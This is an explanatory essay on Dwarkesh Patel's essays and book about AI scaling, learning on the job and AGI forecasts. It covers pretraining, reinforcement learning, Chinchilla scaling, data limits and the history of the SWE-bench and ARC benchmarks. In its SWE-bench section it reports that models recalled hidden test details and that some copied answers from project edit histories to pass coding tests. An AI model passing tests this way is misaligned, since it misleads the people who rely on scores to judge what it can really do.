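# Dwarkesh Patel's essays on scaling, learning on the job and the arrival of AGI

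## The author, the essays and the ideas they assume

Dwarkesh Patel (born 2000) is a writer who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a programme of long interviews about artificial intelligence, science and history. He started it in 2020 as The Lunar Society, while studying computer science at the University of Texas at Austin. Since 2023 he has also published essays about large language models, the text-producing programs behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. He often writes about whether, and how soon, AI companies can turn these models into artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of the thinking work in the economy. In June 2025 he thought the models' inability to learn on the job would delay AGI for years. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence, meaning AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, to arrive by 2030.

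Patel is not an AI researcher, as he says in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) just before betting against a forecast by two researchers at the AI company Anthropic. In *Will scaling work?* (2023) he writes that his "day job is as a podcaster". That job gives him access to people in the field, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever and Andrej Karpathy, who were both at OpenAI from its start. In September 2026 he hosted John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill for *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, the point at which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. In his August 2024 progress update he recalls building some basic demos on top of GPT models during two years in which he was always about to quit the podcast. The episode notes on Metacast's *Dwarkesh Podcast* page disclose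 that he is an angel investor in MatX, a start-up that designs chips, which is worth remembering when he predicts fast progress.

### Pretraining and reinforcement learning

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by repeatedly picking a likely token and adding it to the sequence.

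Pretraining, the first stage, sets the weights. The developer runs a huge body of text through the model and calculates a penalty, or loss, at each position. The loss is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 1/2, the loss is 1 bit. At 1/8 it is 3 bits, and if the model was nearly certain of the right token, it is almost zero. Gradient descent then shifts each weight very slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. Meta trained Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion weights, on 15 trillion tokens this way, according to Patel's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026).

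The computation needed to train a model grows with the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Researchers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations, and "scaling" means raising the computation, the data and the parameters together. In 2023 Patel relies on a rule of thumb known as Chinchilla, after a DeepMind model, which divides any increase evenly, so that 100 times the computation goes to training a model with 10 times the parameters on 10 times the text. The quantities are so large that people talk in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, and Patel worries that listeners hear "5 OOMs" as five times when it means 100,000 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to the June 2025 essay, guessed that a human brain uses maybe 3 × 10²³ FLOP in a lifetime, while AI companies would soon do training runs of 10²⁷.

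A pretrained model is good at continuing text but not necessarily at finishing tasks, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment is proportional to the score, so an attempt that scores zero changes nothing, and a successful attempt makes every step in it more likely, including the pointless ones. When a program can do the scoring, for example by checking whether an answer matches or whether code passes its tests, the method is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR).

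In Patel's coding example of RL, the developer prepares an environment, a software project with one feature missing, and has a thousand copies of the model try to write the feature, each in its own identical copy of the project. Most of them can fail. In 2023, before RL had shown much publicly on language models, his optimistic character described a model that gets one attempt in a hundred right, is rewarded for that one, and improves to ten in a hundred and then ninety. Most of Patel's doubts about RL start from its lack of detailed feedback. Pretraining corrects the model at every token, while an RL attempt that ran for two hours may receive only a single number.

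### Why a session's lessons disappear

After training, the developer freezes the weights and serves the same model to everyone. What a user types goes into the context window and doesn't change the weights. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, made up of the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far, with the model's own replies.

A language model can adapt within its context window without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If it is shown three reports in a firm's house style, it will probably write the fourth in something close to that style. Patel saw this while drafting essays with a model. Its suggestions were bad until he rewrote a whole paragraph by hand, and then they became useful. The model computes a block of numbers for each token in the window and stores it in the key-value cache, which it uses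 to produce each later token. Whatever it learned from Patel's rewrite was in that cache. The next session began with an empty window and the original weights, so he had to start over.

Developers have ways of saving part of what a model picks up during a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, compresses a long session into a written summary and continues from that, and other products keep notes about a user and paste them into later conversations. This works for whatever can be written in a note. Patel complains that Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked out with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

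Why not just keep the whole window, then, and let it grow? Mostly because of memory. For Llama 3 70B, Patel puts the cache at 320 kilobytes per token. Against that, 70 billion weights of 16 bits each, spread over 15 trillion training tokens, come to about 0.075 bits per token, and the ratio between the two is around 35 million. The same figures give another comparison. The weights take up 140 gigabytes, so a session of somewhere over 400,000 tokens needs as much memory for its cache as the entire model does, and that is for one user. (Designers have found ways to shrink the cache since, so these are figures for one older model and not a limit.)

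A model can learn in context from very few examples, but what it learns takes up a lot of space and doesn't last. Learning in the weights is compact and permanent, but gradient descent needs a great many examples to teach a lesson. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) defines sample efficiency as how much data a learner must see in a domain to work in it fluently and competently. People, and models within a session, have high sample efficiency, while models in training have very low sample efficiency.

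### Two senses of continual learning

Patel says the models lack continual learning, a term he uses in two ways without always saying which he means. In the June 2025 essay it means any lasting improvement that comes from doing the job, whatever the mechanism. His standard is a video editor who, after six months, understands the channel, the audience and the boss's taste. In the June 2026 essay on learning on the job, he defines it as the model's weights "getting updated from deployment", which specifies the mechanism.

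A model's weights can change through use without the model learning a particular job, and the reverse may also be possible. The code editor Cursor has a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and keeps learning from more than 400 million requests a day. Its weights change through use, so it does continual learning by the 2026 definition. But it learns only which edits people accept, and no customer ends up with a model that knows how their company works. Conversely, a model with a context window big enough for six months of work might become as useful as a seasoned human editor with its weights untouched. Patel attributes roughly this hope to people who think weight updates may turn out to be unnecessary.

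In the December 2025 essay, Patel expects labs to release something within a year that they will call continual learning. He expects it to be real progress but incomplete, as GPT-3 was for in-context learning, and he expects human-level learning to take another 5 to 10 years. A lab's announcement of continual learning would therefore do little to show whether his forecasts were right.

In his reply to the June 2025 essay, Greenblatt splits on-the-job learning into two abilities: judging reliably whether your own attempt went well, and learning a lot from each attempt. He thinks current models are worse than people at both but improving at both. If he is right, models differ from people here in degree, and ordinary progress might close the gap. In 2025, Patel thought the problem was much harder to solve.

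### The writings and the evidence in them

The dates for essays up to the end of 2025 come from the Dwarkesh Podcast's archive. The main writings, including the book and the pieces from 2026, are these.

- 26 December 2023, *Will scaling work?* Patel stages a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and comes out thinking that scaling, with better algorithms and hardware, will more likely than not produce AGI by 2040.
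- 2025, *The Scaling Era*, with Gavin Leech. Patel and Leech assemble an oral history of AI from 2019 to 2025, mostly out of his podcast interviews, around the idea that training ever larger models drove those years.
- 2 June 2025, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. Models don't improve with practice the way employees do, and until they can, they will replace far fewer office workers than the labs expect.
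- 17 November 2025, *RL is even more information inefficient than you thought*. RL gets much less information out of each sample than supervised learning, in which the model has the right answer to copy (that is how Patel sums the post up later).
- 2 December 2025, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. Labs are paying to train skills such as using Excel into models in advance. If models will soon learn on the job the effort is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not imminent.
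- 8 June 2026, *The sample efficiency black hole*. Recent progress owes more to wider and better data than to models learning more from each example. Patel released a narrated version on 19 June as *The data black hole at the center of AI*.
- June 2026, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Practice on checkable tasks may not carry over to things like politics or running a business, so the next gains should come from models learning in use.
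- 2026, a training study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Better data explains more of the improvement in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs do.
- 13 November 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*. AI has become startlingly good at well-defined mathematical problems, AI research is largely made of similar problems, and automating it will bring superintelligence by 2030.
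- 24 November 2026, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*. In a conversation with his general manager, Max Farrens, Patel defends the forecast while granting that current AIs are worse than humans at almost everything.

The forecasts in this list also differ partly because Patel was not always forecasting the same thing. In 2023 he was asking about AI that could automate most cognitive labour. By December 2025 he used AGI to mean AI that could completely automate something like 95% of knowledge-work jobs, and in November 2026 he was forecasting superintelligence, a higher bar still.

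Patel's evidence also changes between essays, so it helps to ask what kind each one offers and how much that kind can show. In 2023 he relies mostly on trend lines, such as benchmark scores that rose with computation. These are evidence about what the benchmark measures, over the range already tested, and his own Skeptic points out that several popular benchmarks mostly test memory. His interviews add testimony from people with unpublished knowledge, who often can't share what they know, and some of them gain if investors believe in scaling.

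The June 2025 essay rests on more than a hundred hours Patel spent trying to get models to do chores for his podcast. That is good evidence that the models were failing at those chores, but much weaker evidence about what holds AI back in other jobs. Greenblatt suspected that some simple extra training would have fixed even the podcast problems. The December essay depends on inferring a company's expectations from its spending, which works only as far as the company knows what it is doing. An experiment like the one with Han is easier to check, but it covers public datasets and designs, and the leading labs publish little about theirs.

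For his forecast of November 2026, Patel has measurements of research speed. The one he puts first comes from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. As Patel reports it, METR concluded that work on well-scoped tasks was going twice as fast as a year before, mostly because of AI. This evidence is far more direct than anything he had in 2023, but it covers only well-scoped tasks at one company. How much it shows about AI research as a whole depends on how much of that research consists of such tasks.

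## Trends: the 2023 dialogue "Will scaling work?"

In *Will scaling work?*, which is on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Patel's two invented characters, the Believer and the Skeptic, debate whether developers can keep making language models better by making them bigger. At the end, Patel says he thinks AGI is a lot further away if scaling stops working.

### The Skeptic's sum

The Skeptic first claims that developers will run out of high-quality text in 2024. An AI would need about 10³⁵ FLOP of training to write a scientific paper, which the Skeptic considers the minimum ability needed to take over AI research. The biggest models of 2023 used nine orders of magnitude less, or roughly 10²⁶. To estimate how much more text this would require, the Skeptic uses the Chinchilla rule, which splits extra computation evenly between a larger model and more text.

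The rule comes from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, from 70 million parameters to over 16 billion, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A training run takes roughly C ≈ 6ND FLOP, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so with C fixed, a bigger model means less text. They fitted the final loss to a formula:

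L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since text is partly unpredictable. The A term is the penalty for too small a model, and the B term is the penalty for too little text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows mathematically that because the exponents α and β are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes as the compute budget C grows. The best numbers of tokens and parameters therefore both grow roughly as the square root of C. The usual rule of thumb, repeated in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is 20 tokens per parameter.

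Developers had been training models quite differently. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which was four times the size. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Other groups have replicated the finding that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate, according to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI.

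So data accounts for 4.5 of the Skeptic's nine orders of magnitude, or about 32,000 times as much text. The Skeptic rounds this up to five, or 100,000 times, which roughly triples the shortfall. In a footnote, Patel says a developer could depart from the Chinchilla ratio, but he thinks this would only make up for a slight lack of data.

The Skeptic has two objections to the idea that models could produce their own training data. The idea follows DeepMind's AlphaGo, which got very good at Go partly by playing against itself. A game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo could tell whether it had done well, but a new piece of reasoning has no such test. AlphaGo's search also took a huge amount of computation for one board game, and a model would have to search "the space of all possible human thought".

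### How much weight 10³⁵ can bear

Patel doesn't derive the 10³⁵ figure, which he attributes to "handwavy scaling curves". It seems to come from *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) by Barnett and Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch and whom Patel thanks for comments. They ask how much training a model would need before an expert couldn't tell its writing from a person's.

Their method uses the gap between a model's loss and E. The gap measures how badly the model predicts, and it is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge trying to decide whether a person or the model wrote the text. Suppose the gap is 0.01 bits per token. A judge who begins undecided and wants to be 90% sure needs about 2.5 bits on average, or about 250 tokens. Human judges need more text, but nobody has measured how much more, so staff at Epoch AI guessed. The median guess in Epoch's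 later interactive version of the method is 53 times as much, or more than 13,000 tokens in this example. The average scientific paper is about 5,600 tokens, so an expert could read a whole paper by this model without being sure who wrote it. Barnett and Besiroglu would then count the model as competent at writing papers.

Running the Chinchilla formula backwards then gives the FLOP needed for any chosen length of convincing text. They never state 10³⁵ as a result, so Patel probably read it off their chart. They call their estimate highly speculative, and it assumes the formula holds about ten orders of magnitude beyond the largest training runs of the time.

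The Skeptic also treats the estimate as the computation an AI must have, while Barnett and Besiroglu describe it as a soft upper bound, an amount that would be enough. An AI could be good at research and still write in a way that reveals it is an AI, and there may be ways to make a scientist that take less computation than training a model to imitate scientists one token at a time. Epoch AI corrects for this in the interactive model by multiplying the number of orders of magnitude between 10²⁵ FLOP and the estimate by five sevenths, which lowers the Skeptic's figure from 10³⁵ to about 10³².

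With its default settings, the interactive model gives a 57% chance of transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) by 2030. The Skeptic's 10³⁵ therefore comes from a method that gave its own builders a very early date, though Epoch AI doesn't present that date as its considered view. When Convergence Analysis, a research group, tried other plausible values for the two guessed inputs, the handicap of human judges and the length of convincing text, the median date moved decades later. I wouldn't trust the date, or the 10³⁵ even to within several orders of magnitude.

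The claim that text would run out in 2024 is easier to check. Epoch had predicted the same thing in 2022. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) revised that prediction, partly because carefully filtered web pages had turned out to be at least as good as books and papers, and partly because models can train on the same text several times without much harm. It estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. They would run out sooner if they trained small models on far more text than the Chinchilla-optimal amount, which many do because small models are cheaper to run.

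At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10³⁵ FLOP needs around 6 × 10¹⁷ tokens, about 1,900 times the stock of 300 trillion. A run of 10³² FLOP needs about 60 times the stock. The Skeptic's worry still holds in a weaker form, because Villalobos and colleagues calculate that the stock is enough for a run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that growing the model without adding data gives the equivalent of at most two more orders of magnitude before the gains level off. They think progress after 2030 will need something new, like synthetic data or more efficient learning, and they expect developers to find it. Epoch AI estimates that delays inside the hardware would also limit the size of training runs, and the low end of its range for that limit is 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Nobody is likely to do a literal 10³⁵ FLOP run, so reaching that level of ability will require better algorithms.

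### Reinforcement learning as a way round the data

The Believer thinks the Skeptic has missed how strange it is that the size of the internet might be all that stands between a few hundred lines of code and a human-level mind. If so, minds are surprisingly easy to make. GPT-4 cost about 0.03% of Microsoft's yearly revenue, and it worked even though much of its training text was e-commerce junk and predicting the next token has little to do with the work people want done. The Believer would therefore not be surprised if synthetic data worked too.

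The Believer's mechanism is reinforcement learning, which can build on a success rate of one in a hundred. Once the model is reliable at 500-line code changes, the trainer moves on to 1,000-line ones. The model judging the reasoning doesn't have to be perfect, only better at evaluating reasoning than at producing it, and the Believer thinks GPT-4 already was. He explains why people need far less data than a model by pointing to evolution, which had hundreds of millions of years of data and encoded some of the results in the genome.

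The Believer's other evidence is that lab researchers are confident, though they can't say why. Patel quotes Amodei's guess that data won't be a blocker. The Skeptic discounts the opinions of people with money or feelings invested in scaling. He says RL brings out abilities that pretraining has already put into a model, and that "no one has demonstrated a method" for using it to add new ones, a claim that later results can test. He doesn't expect a new architecture to help, since it would need to improve sample efficiency by more than the switch from LSTMs, a 1990s type of network, to the transformers behind current models. And if a model is still a mediocre reasoner after reading what a person would take 20,000 years to read, he sees little reason to think 2 billion years' worth would fix it.

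### Has scaling worked so far?

In reply, the Believer points out that benchmark performance had improved steadily over eight orders of magnitude of computation, and that OpenAI had forecast GPT-4's performance from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation. He expects steady improvement over the next eight orders of magnitude too, and thinks that much scaling would probably produce models able to speed up AI research.

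The Skeptic agrees that the loss falls smoothly but questions whether lower loss brings general ability. He says models already predict the next token better than people do, and nobody hires people to do that. The Believer points to benchmarks like MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. The Skeptic replies that one of the MMLU questions he picked at random asks who was president when Bill Clinton was born. He thinks a model trained on the internet should know that, and that knowing it shows very little. He also sees a plateau, because Google's Gemini Ultra scored about the same as GPT-4 with an estimated five times the computation.

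The Skeptic argues that models match or beat the average person on benchmarks that reward memory but do very poorly on SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix real software problems, and on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles. GPT-4 scored 1.7% on SWE-bench and Claude 2 scored 4.8%. He adds that no common benchmark measures whether an AI can do a job for a month. His last example is the "reversal curse", in which a model that knows who Tom Cruise's mother is may still be unable to say who her son is.

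The Believer blames Gemini's score on Google's algorithms, which he thinks were less advanced than OpenAI's. He notes that GPT-4 used about 100 times the computation of GPT-3 and was far better. Developers could scale GPT-4 up another 10,000 times before spending 1% of world GDP, and more efficient training and hardware might add the equivalent of another 10,000. Britain spent 7% of its GDP on railways in 1847, so spending 1% isn't absurd. He calls the model this would produce GPT-8 and imagines millions of copies of it working on GPT-9.

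The Believer wants eight more orders of magnitude, close to the nine the Skeptic says are necessary. But the Believer counts better algorithms towards his total, and a better algorithm can get more ability out of the same text. The Skeptic's data problem applies to raw growth in model and dataset, so the data gap he describes is smaller for the Believer. How much smaller depends on how much algorithms improve, which neither of them estimates.

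### Do models understand the world?

The Believer says a model has to learn some evolutionary theory to predict the next paragraph of a book about evolution. He argues that gradient descent favours compact ways of predicting the text, and the most compact way to predict a physics textbook is to understand physics. As evidence, he points out that training a model on code makes it better at reasoning in ordinary language, which suggests that it picks up a structure common to both. He also cites researchers who trained a small transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello and could reconstruct the position on the board from the network's internal activations.

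The Skeptic answers that a compression isn't the same as the ability to compress. Einstein was intelligent because he could come up with relativity, and knowing the theory afterwards didn't make him more intelligent. Gradient descent did the compressing that produced the model, so even a very good compression is little evidence of whether the model could find the next theory itself. I think this is the Skeptic's best point, and it doesn't depend on any estimate of FLOP or data, but it's hard to turn into a prediction. The Othello result counts against the idea that models only store surface patterns, but the Skeptic can accept it and keep the rest of his argument.

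The Believer advises looking at the trend line rather than arguing from theory. He points out that engineers built steam engines long before anyone had worked out thermodynamics, and that chip makers have kept Moore's law going for decades even though no law of physics requires it to continue.

What the trend line shows depends on the quantity plotted. The GPT-4 forecast was about loss on a body of code, and it's good evidence that loss falls predictably over the range people had tested and a few orders of magnitude beyond. Predicting the ability to do research from loss requires a second relationship, which nobody had measured. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but a score can't rise above 100%. A trend also can't show whether its inputs will last. Throughout the eight orders of magnitude of steady improvement, developers could always find more text. Patel concedes much of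 this in his own voice when he calls the theoretical reasons for expecting scaling to continue "murky" and the generality of the benchmarks "debatable".

In an appendix, Patel adds two arguments that he says he doesn't understand well enough to weigh. One is about learning from a single insight. A child who is told that the sun is at the centre of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently. A model that knew no astronomy would learn almost nothing from one copy of Copernicus, because each example changes its weights only slightly. The Believer hopes that larger models will learn from single insights through "grokking", in which a network trained far past the point of memorising its examples suddenly starts to generalise from them. The Skeptic says that grokking is orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning. Patel returns to this problem in his 2025 and 2026 essays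 on learning from experience.

The Believer's other argument is that primates happened to evolve a brain design that scales well, as transformers do. It draws on the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that a human brain has as many neurons as you'd expect in a primate brain of its size, while larger rodent brains have far fewer than their size would suggest. But this evidence is about neuron counts, and it gives no reason to think that a language model's design will scale to human ability.

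### Patel's verdict

Patel gives a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, gets to AGI by 2040. He gives a 30% chance that the Skeptic is right and that language models, and anything roughly like them, won't get there. He leans towards the Believer mostly because of the track record. People who believed in scaling had described the coming progress years before, and none of the sceptics had predicted a model that was as good as GPT-4 but still a lookup table. He's fairly sure that a model which reached the floor, E, could automate most cognitive work. He is less sure that models will get near it, and thinks they have no chance without synthetic data or self-play.

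The two options leave out the possibility that language models reach AGI later, say in 2045. The 70% also covers much more than scaling in the narrow sense, since it includes whatever algorithms researchers invent by 2040, and a new learning method might well count.

He also thinks that unpublished research would shorten his timelines if he could see it. A friend who worked at one of the labs had told him that nothing worth reading gets published any more, so Patel assumes the labs have promising results. That's reasonable, but labs keep quiet about failures too. In 2023 an outsider couldn't have known whether the unpublished work on self-play was going well or badly, though in this case the next two years proved him right.

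### SWE-bench after 2023

The Skeptic's two SWE-bench figures, 1.7% for GPT-4 and 4.8% for Claude 2, come from an easier version of the test. Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *SWE-bench*, collected 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 popular Python projects. The model gets the report and some of the project's code and has to write a change that makes the project's tests pass. In the easier version, the researchers gave the model exactly the files that the human fix had edited. When a search tool chose the files instead, which is more realistic, Claude 2 solved 1.96% and GPT-4 solved none. GPT-4 was too expensive to run on everything, so the researchers tested it on a random 574 problems, and its 1.7% represents ten solved.

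In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems that software engineers had checked. By February 2026 the best score on it was 80.9%. The Skeptic had picked SWE-bench as a benchmark that measures real ability, and within about two years models went from solving almost none of the problems to solving most of them. Anyone who took the low scores as a sign of a permanent limit was badly wrong.

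The comparison isn't like for like, though. Jimenez and colleagues had each model write its change in one go, without running any code, while later models work in a loop, reading the errors and trying again. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, the group upgraded its environments, token limits and the software around the models in February 2026, and the key models it re-tested scored significantly higher. Higher scores can therefore come partly from better tools rather than better models.

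The benchmark itself also had flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores. OpenAI reviewed 138 problems that its model o3 hadn't solved consistently over 64 runs and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. One set of tests required a function with a particular name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct solution under another name would fail. If nobody could solve the flawed problems without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be around 84%, and the best models were close to that.

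The other problem is that models were trained on material that gives away some of the answers. Every model that OpenAI probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled which software release had introduced the option that the hidden tests checked for. A reader had raised this possibility in a comment on Patel's essay in December 2023, pointing out that internet text contains stranger things than people expect, and that outsiders can't judge a score without knowing the training data, which the companies keep secret.

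Jimenez and colleagues had looked for this in 2023 by comparing models' scores on problems from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. The exception was GPT-4, which scored 1.96% on the older problems and zero on the newer ones, but there were so few problems that this could be chance.

I doubt memorization explains most of the rise, because the projects were already public in 2023, when models trained on public code solved about 2% of the tasks. But OpenAI says recent gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it, so the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in the half-year before the audit shows very little. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of its tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test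 is broken* adds that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models were copying answers from the projects' edit histories.

### ARC and the claim about reinforcement learning

ARC followed the same pattern. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old ones doesn't help much. In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and in July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported 97.5% for Claude Opus 5. The foundation has also released harder versions. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the model in small interactive worlds, and the best early score was about 0.5%. By September GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's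 own features for managing context, so here, too, the score depends on the model's tools as well as the model.

Models like o3 are also the main evidence on the Skeptic's claim about RL. Developers use RL to train these reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering. The clearest public case, R1-Zero, is very close to the Believer's story. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which described the model in January 2025, applied RL directly to a pretrained model, rewarding correct and properly formatted answers. During training, the model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics contest, rose from about 16% to over 70%.

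The Skeptic could still say that RL had brought out abilities the pretrained models already had. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yang Yue and colleagues gave models many attempts at each problem. RL-trained models did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts the pretrained models solved as many problems or more. This suggests that RL made good answers more likely without making new ones possible. That limit may not matter much to users, since a model that gives the right answer once in a hundred tries is useless unless something can pick that answer out. It matters more for the Skeptic's data problem, because if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, developers will eventually need more from pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested fairly small amounts of RL on public models, and the leading labs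 may get different results from much larger amounts.

High scores on SWE-bench and ARC still don't show whether the Skeptic was right about a job that lasts a month, because the typical SWE-bench fix changes about 15 lines of code and an ARC puzzle takes minutes. Patel returned to this point in his June 2025 essay.

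## Interviews as testimony: the book The Scaling Era

*The Scaling Era: An Oral History of AI, 2019–2025* collects the kind of testimony that the Skeptic discounted in *Will scaling work?* Stripe Press, the publishing arm of the payments company Stripe, released the ebook on 25 March 2025, according to saahityaedams' *The Scaling Era Book Review* (2025). The bookshop Tattered Cover gives 8 October as the American hardback's release date in its listing, *The Scaling Era* (2025). Patel's co-author, Gavin Leech, is a machine learning researcher who co-founded the consultancy Arb. He used to be the podcast's head of research, according to Arena's review, *Dwarkesh Patel's Chronicle of Intelligence*.

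### How Patel and Leech put it together

For *The Scaling Era* (2025), Patel and Leech cut the interviews into short passages and sorted them by subject into eight chapters: Scaling, Evals (tests of what models can do), Internals (what goes on inside the network), Safety, Inputs (the chips, power and data that training needs), Impact, Explosion (AI speeding up AI research) and Timelines. Each chapter has an introduction followed by about a dozen passages, laid out like a script, with definitions in the margins. According to the publisher's description, the book also includes two interviews that Patel had never released, with Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

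The appendix reprints Patel's 2023 dialogue, an essay by the blogger Nostalgebraist, and part of "The Scaling Hypothesis" by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who thinks bigger networks will keep gaining abilities. It also includes "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton says methods that use more computation have always eventually beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Patel interviewed Sutton after the book came out and found him more cautious about what scaling alone can do.

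The sorting puts very different arguments side by side. On launch day, in the question-and-answer episode *AMA*, Patel gave the example of Carl Shulman, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, talking about how primate brains scale. On the next page, the economist Tyler Cowen might be explaining why bottlenecks will prevent explosive economic growth. The two views are compatible, since scale could produce very capable AI that the economy takes decades to absorb. Patel said he only saw how some of the ideas connected when he read them this way, even though he had been present for all of the conversations.

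*The Scaling Era* presents its speakers without introductions and keeps their biographies in the back. *Between Hype and History*, a spring 2026 review essay in American Affairs, approves of this because it puts the ideas ahead of the personalities. But a reader can also take in a claim about scaling without knowing who pays the person making it.

### When the era began and why Patel expects it to end

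In Bankless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, a 2025 podcast interview about the book, Patel says the scaling era began gradually, as more and more people noticed how much of AI's progress came from computation. In 2012 Sutskever and others got a neural network to recognise images far better than hand-written programs could. In 2018 Amodei, then at OpenAI, wrote a secret memo called "Big Blob of Compute". As Patel retells it, the memo said that the wrong data or starting weights can ruin a training run, but that AGI is otherwise a matter of computation. Papers on scaling laws followed, including DeepMind's Chinchilla paper. Arena dates these papers to between 2020 and 2022. The year in the book's title, 2019, is when OpenAI released GPT-2 and Sutton published his essay.

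Patel says the computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold every year for a decade. Nine years of that growth would multiply it by about 260,000, which fits his remark that developers now use hundreds of thousands of times more than in the early 2010s. He attributes this partly to luck, because people had spent decades filling the internet with text, gamers had paid for the development of suitable chips, and the transformer could use both. Sutskever calls internet text the fossil fuel of AI, which implies that it will run out.

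The computation used to train AI models can't keep quadrupling every year for long, since five more years at that rate would multiply it by about a thousand. Patel expects this growth to end by 2028, or 2030 at the latest, because developers will run short of electricity and of capacity in the most advanced chip factories, and because training would take too large a share of GDP. So he asks whether AGI will arrive before the growth ends.

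Leech gave his own view of these limits in February 2026, in Pathways to Progress' *What a Single AI Benchmark Result Actually Costs*, a conversation with a group that had been reading the book. He thinks electricity limits developers less than it did, because they have learned to spread one training run over several data centres kilometres apart. Electrical transformers are still hard to get, since a small industry builds them to order from a special steel. He also doubts the claim, common among people at the labs, that they can now turn computation into as much training data as investors will pay for. He thinks learning from good human data is still worth more.

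The book's framing was already becoming dated when the hardback appeared. Patel and Leech stopped collecting material in November 2024, two months before DeepSeek described how reinforcement learning (RL) had taught R1-Zero to reason. By mid-2025 Patel told Bankless that pretraining seemed to be levelling off. OpenAI had made GPT-4.5 by the older method of building a bigger model, and it had disappointed, while RL seemed to be working. If the scaling era means the years when developers improved models mainly by enlarging pretraining, it may have been ending as Patel and Leech finished the book. American Affairs uses the term more broadly, for the period in which benchmark scores keep following the trend, and on that basis says the era "is certainly not over yet".

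### What sorting by theme does to the disagreements

On pages 23 to 27, four people discuss scaling and why it works. Amodei says "we still don't know". Kaplan, who trained as a physicist, explains it in terms of data manifolds. Roughly, real data vary in far fewer ways than the number of values needed to record them. As the data and the model grow, they fill in that smaller space more finely, and the error falls smoothly. Sutskever then discusses whether learning to predict the next token will lead to real reasoning, and Shulman turns to biological evolution.

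Amodei and Kaplan are talking about why the loss falls so regularly, while Sutskever is talking about whether a lower loss brings general ability, the step the Skeptic refused to take in 2023. Kaplan could be right about the loss even if Sutskever is wrong about reasoning. Shulman argues by analogy. When Patel retells the analogy to Bankless, he adds that birds' neuron counts also keep pace with brain size, but that birds couldn't fly with much heavier heads. One of the four has just said that nobody has an explanation, and Patel, who has put the question to many researchers, agrees. "I don't think we understand," he told Bankless.

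The last chapter collects the guests' answers on when AGI will arrive, which range from 2025 to 2040. Some guests decline to answer. According to a footnote to the chapter's title, quoted in Arena, each guest uses a different definition of AGI, although American Affairs calls the collection an "apples-to-apples comparison". Two people with identical expectations about the technology might therefore answer 2025 and 2035, if the first means a program that can talk like an educated person and the second means one that can do every office job.

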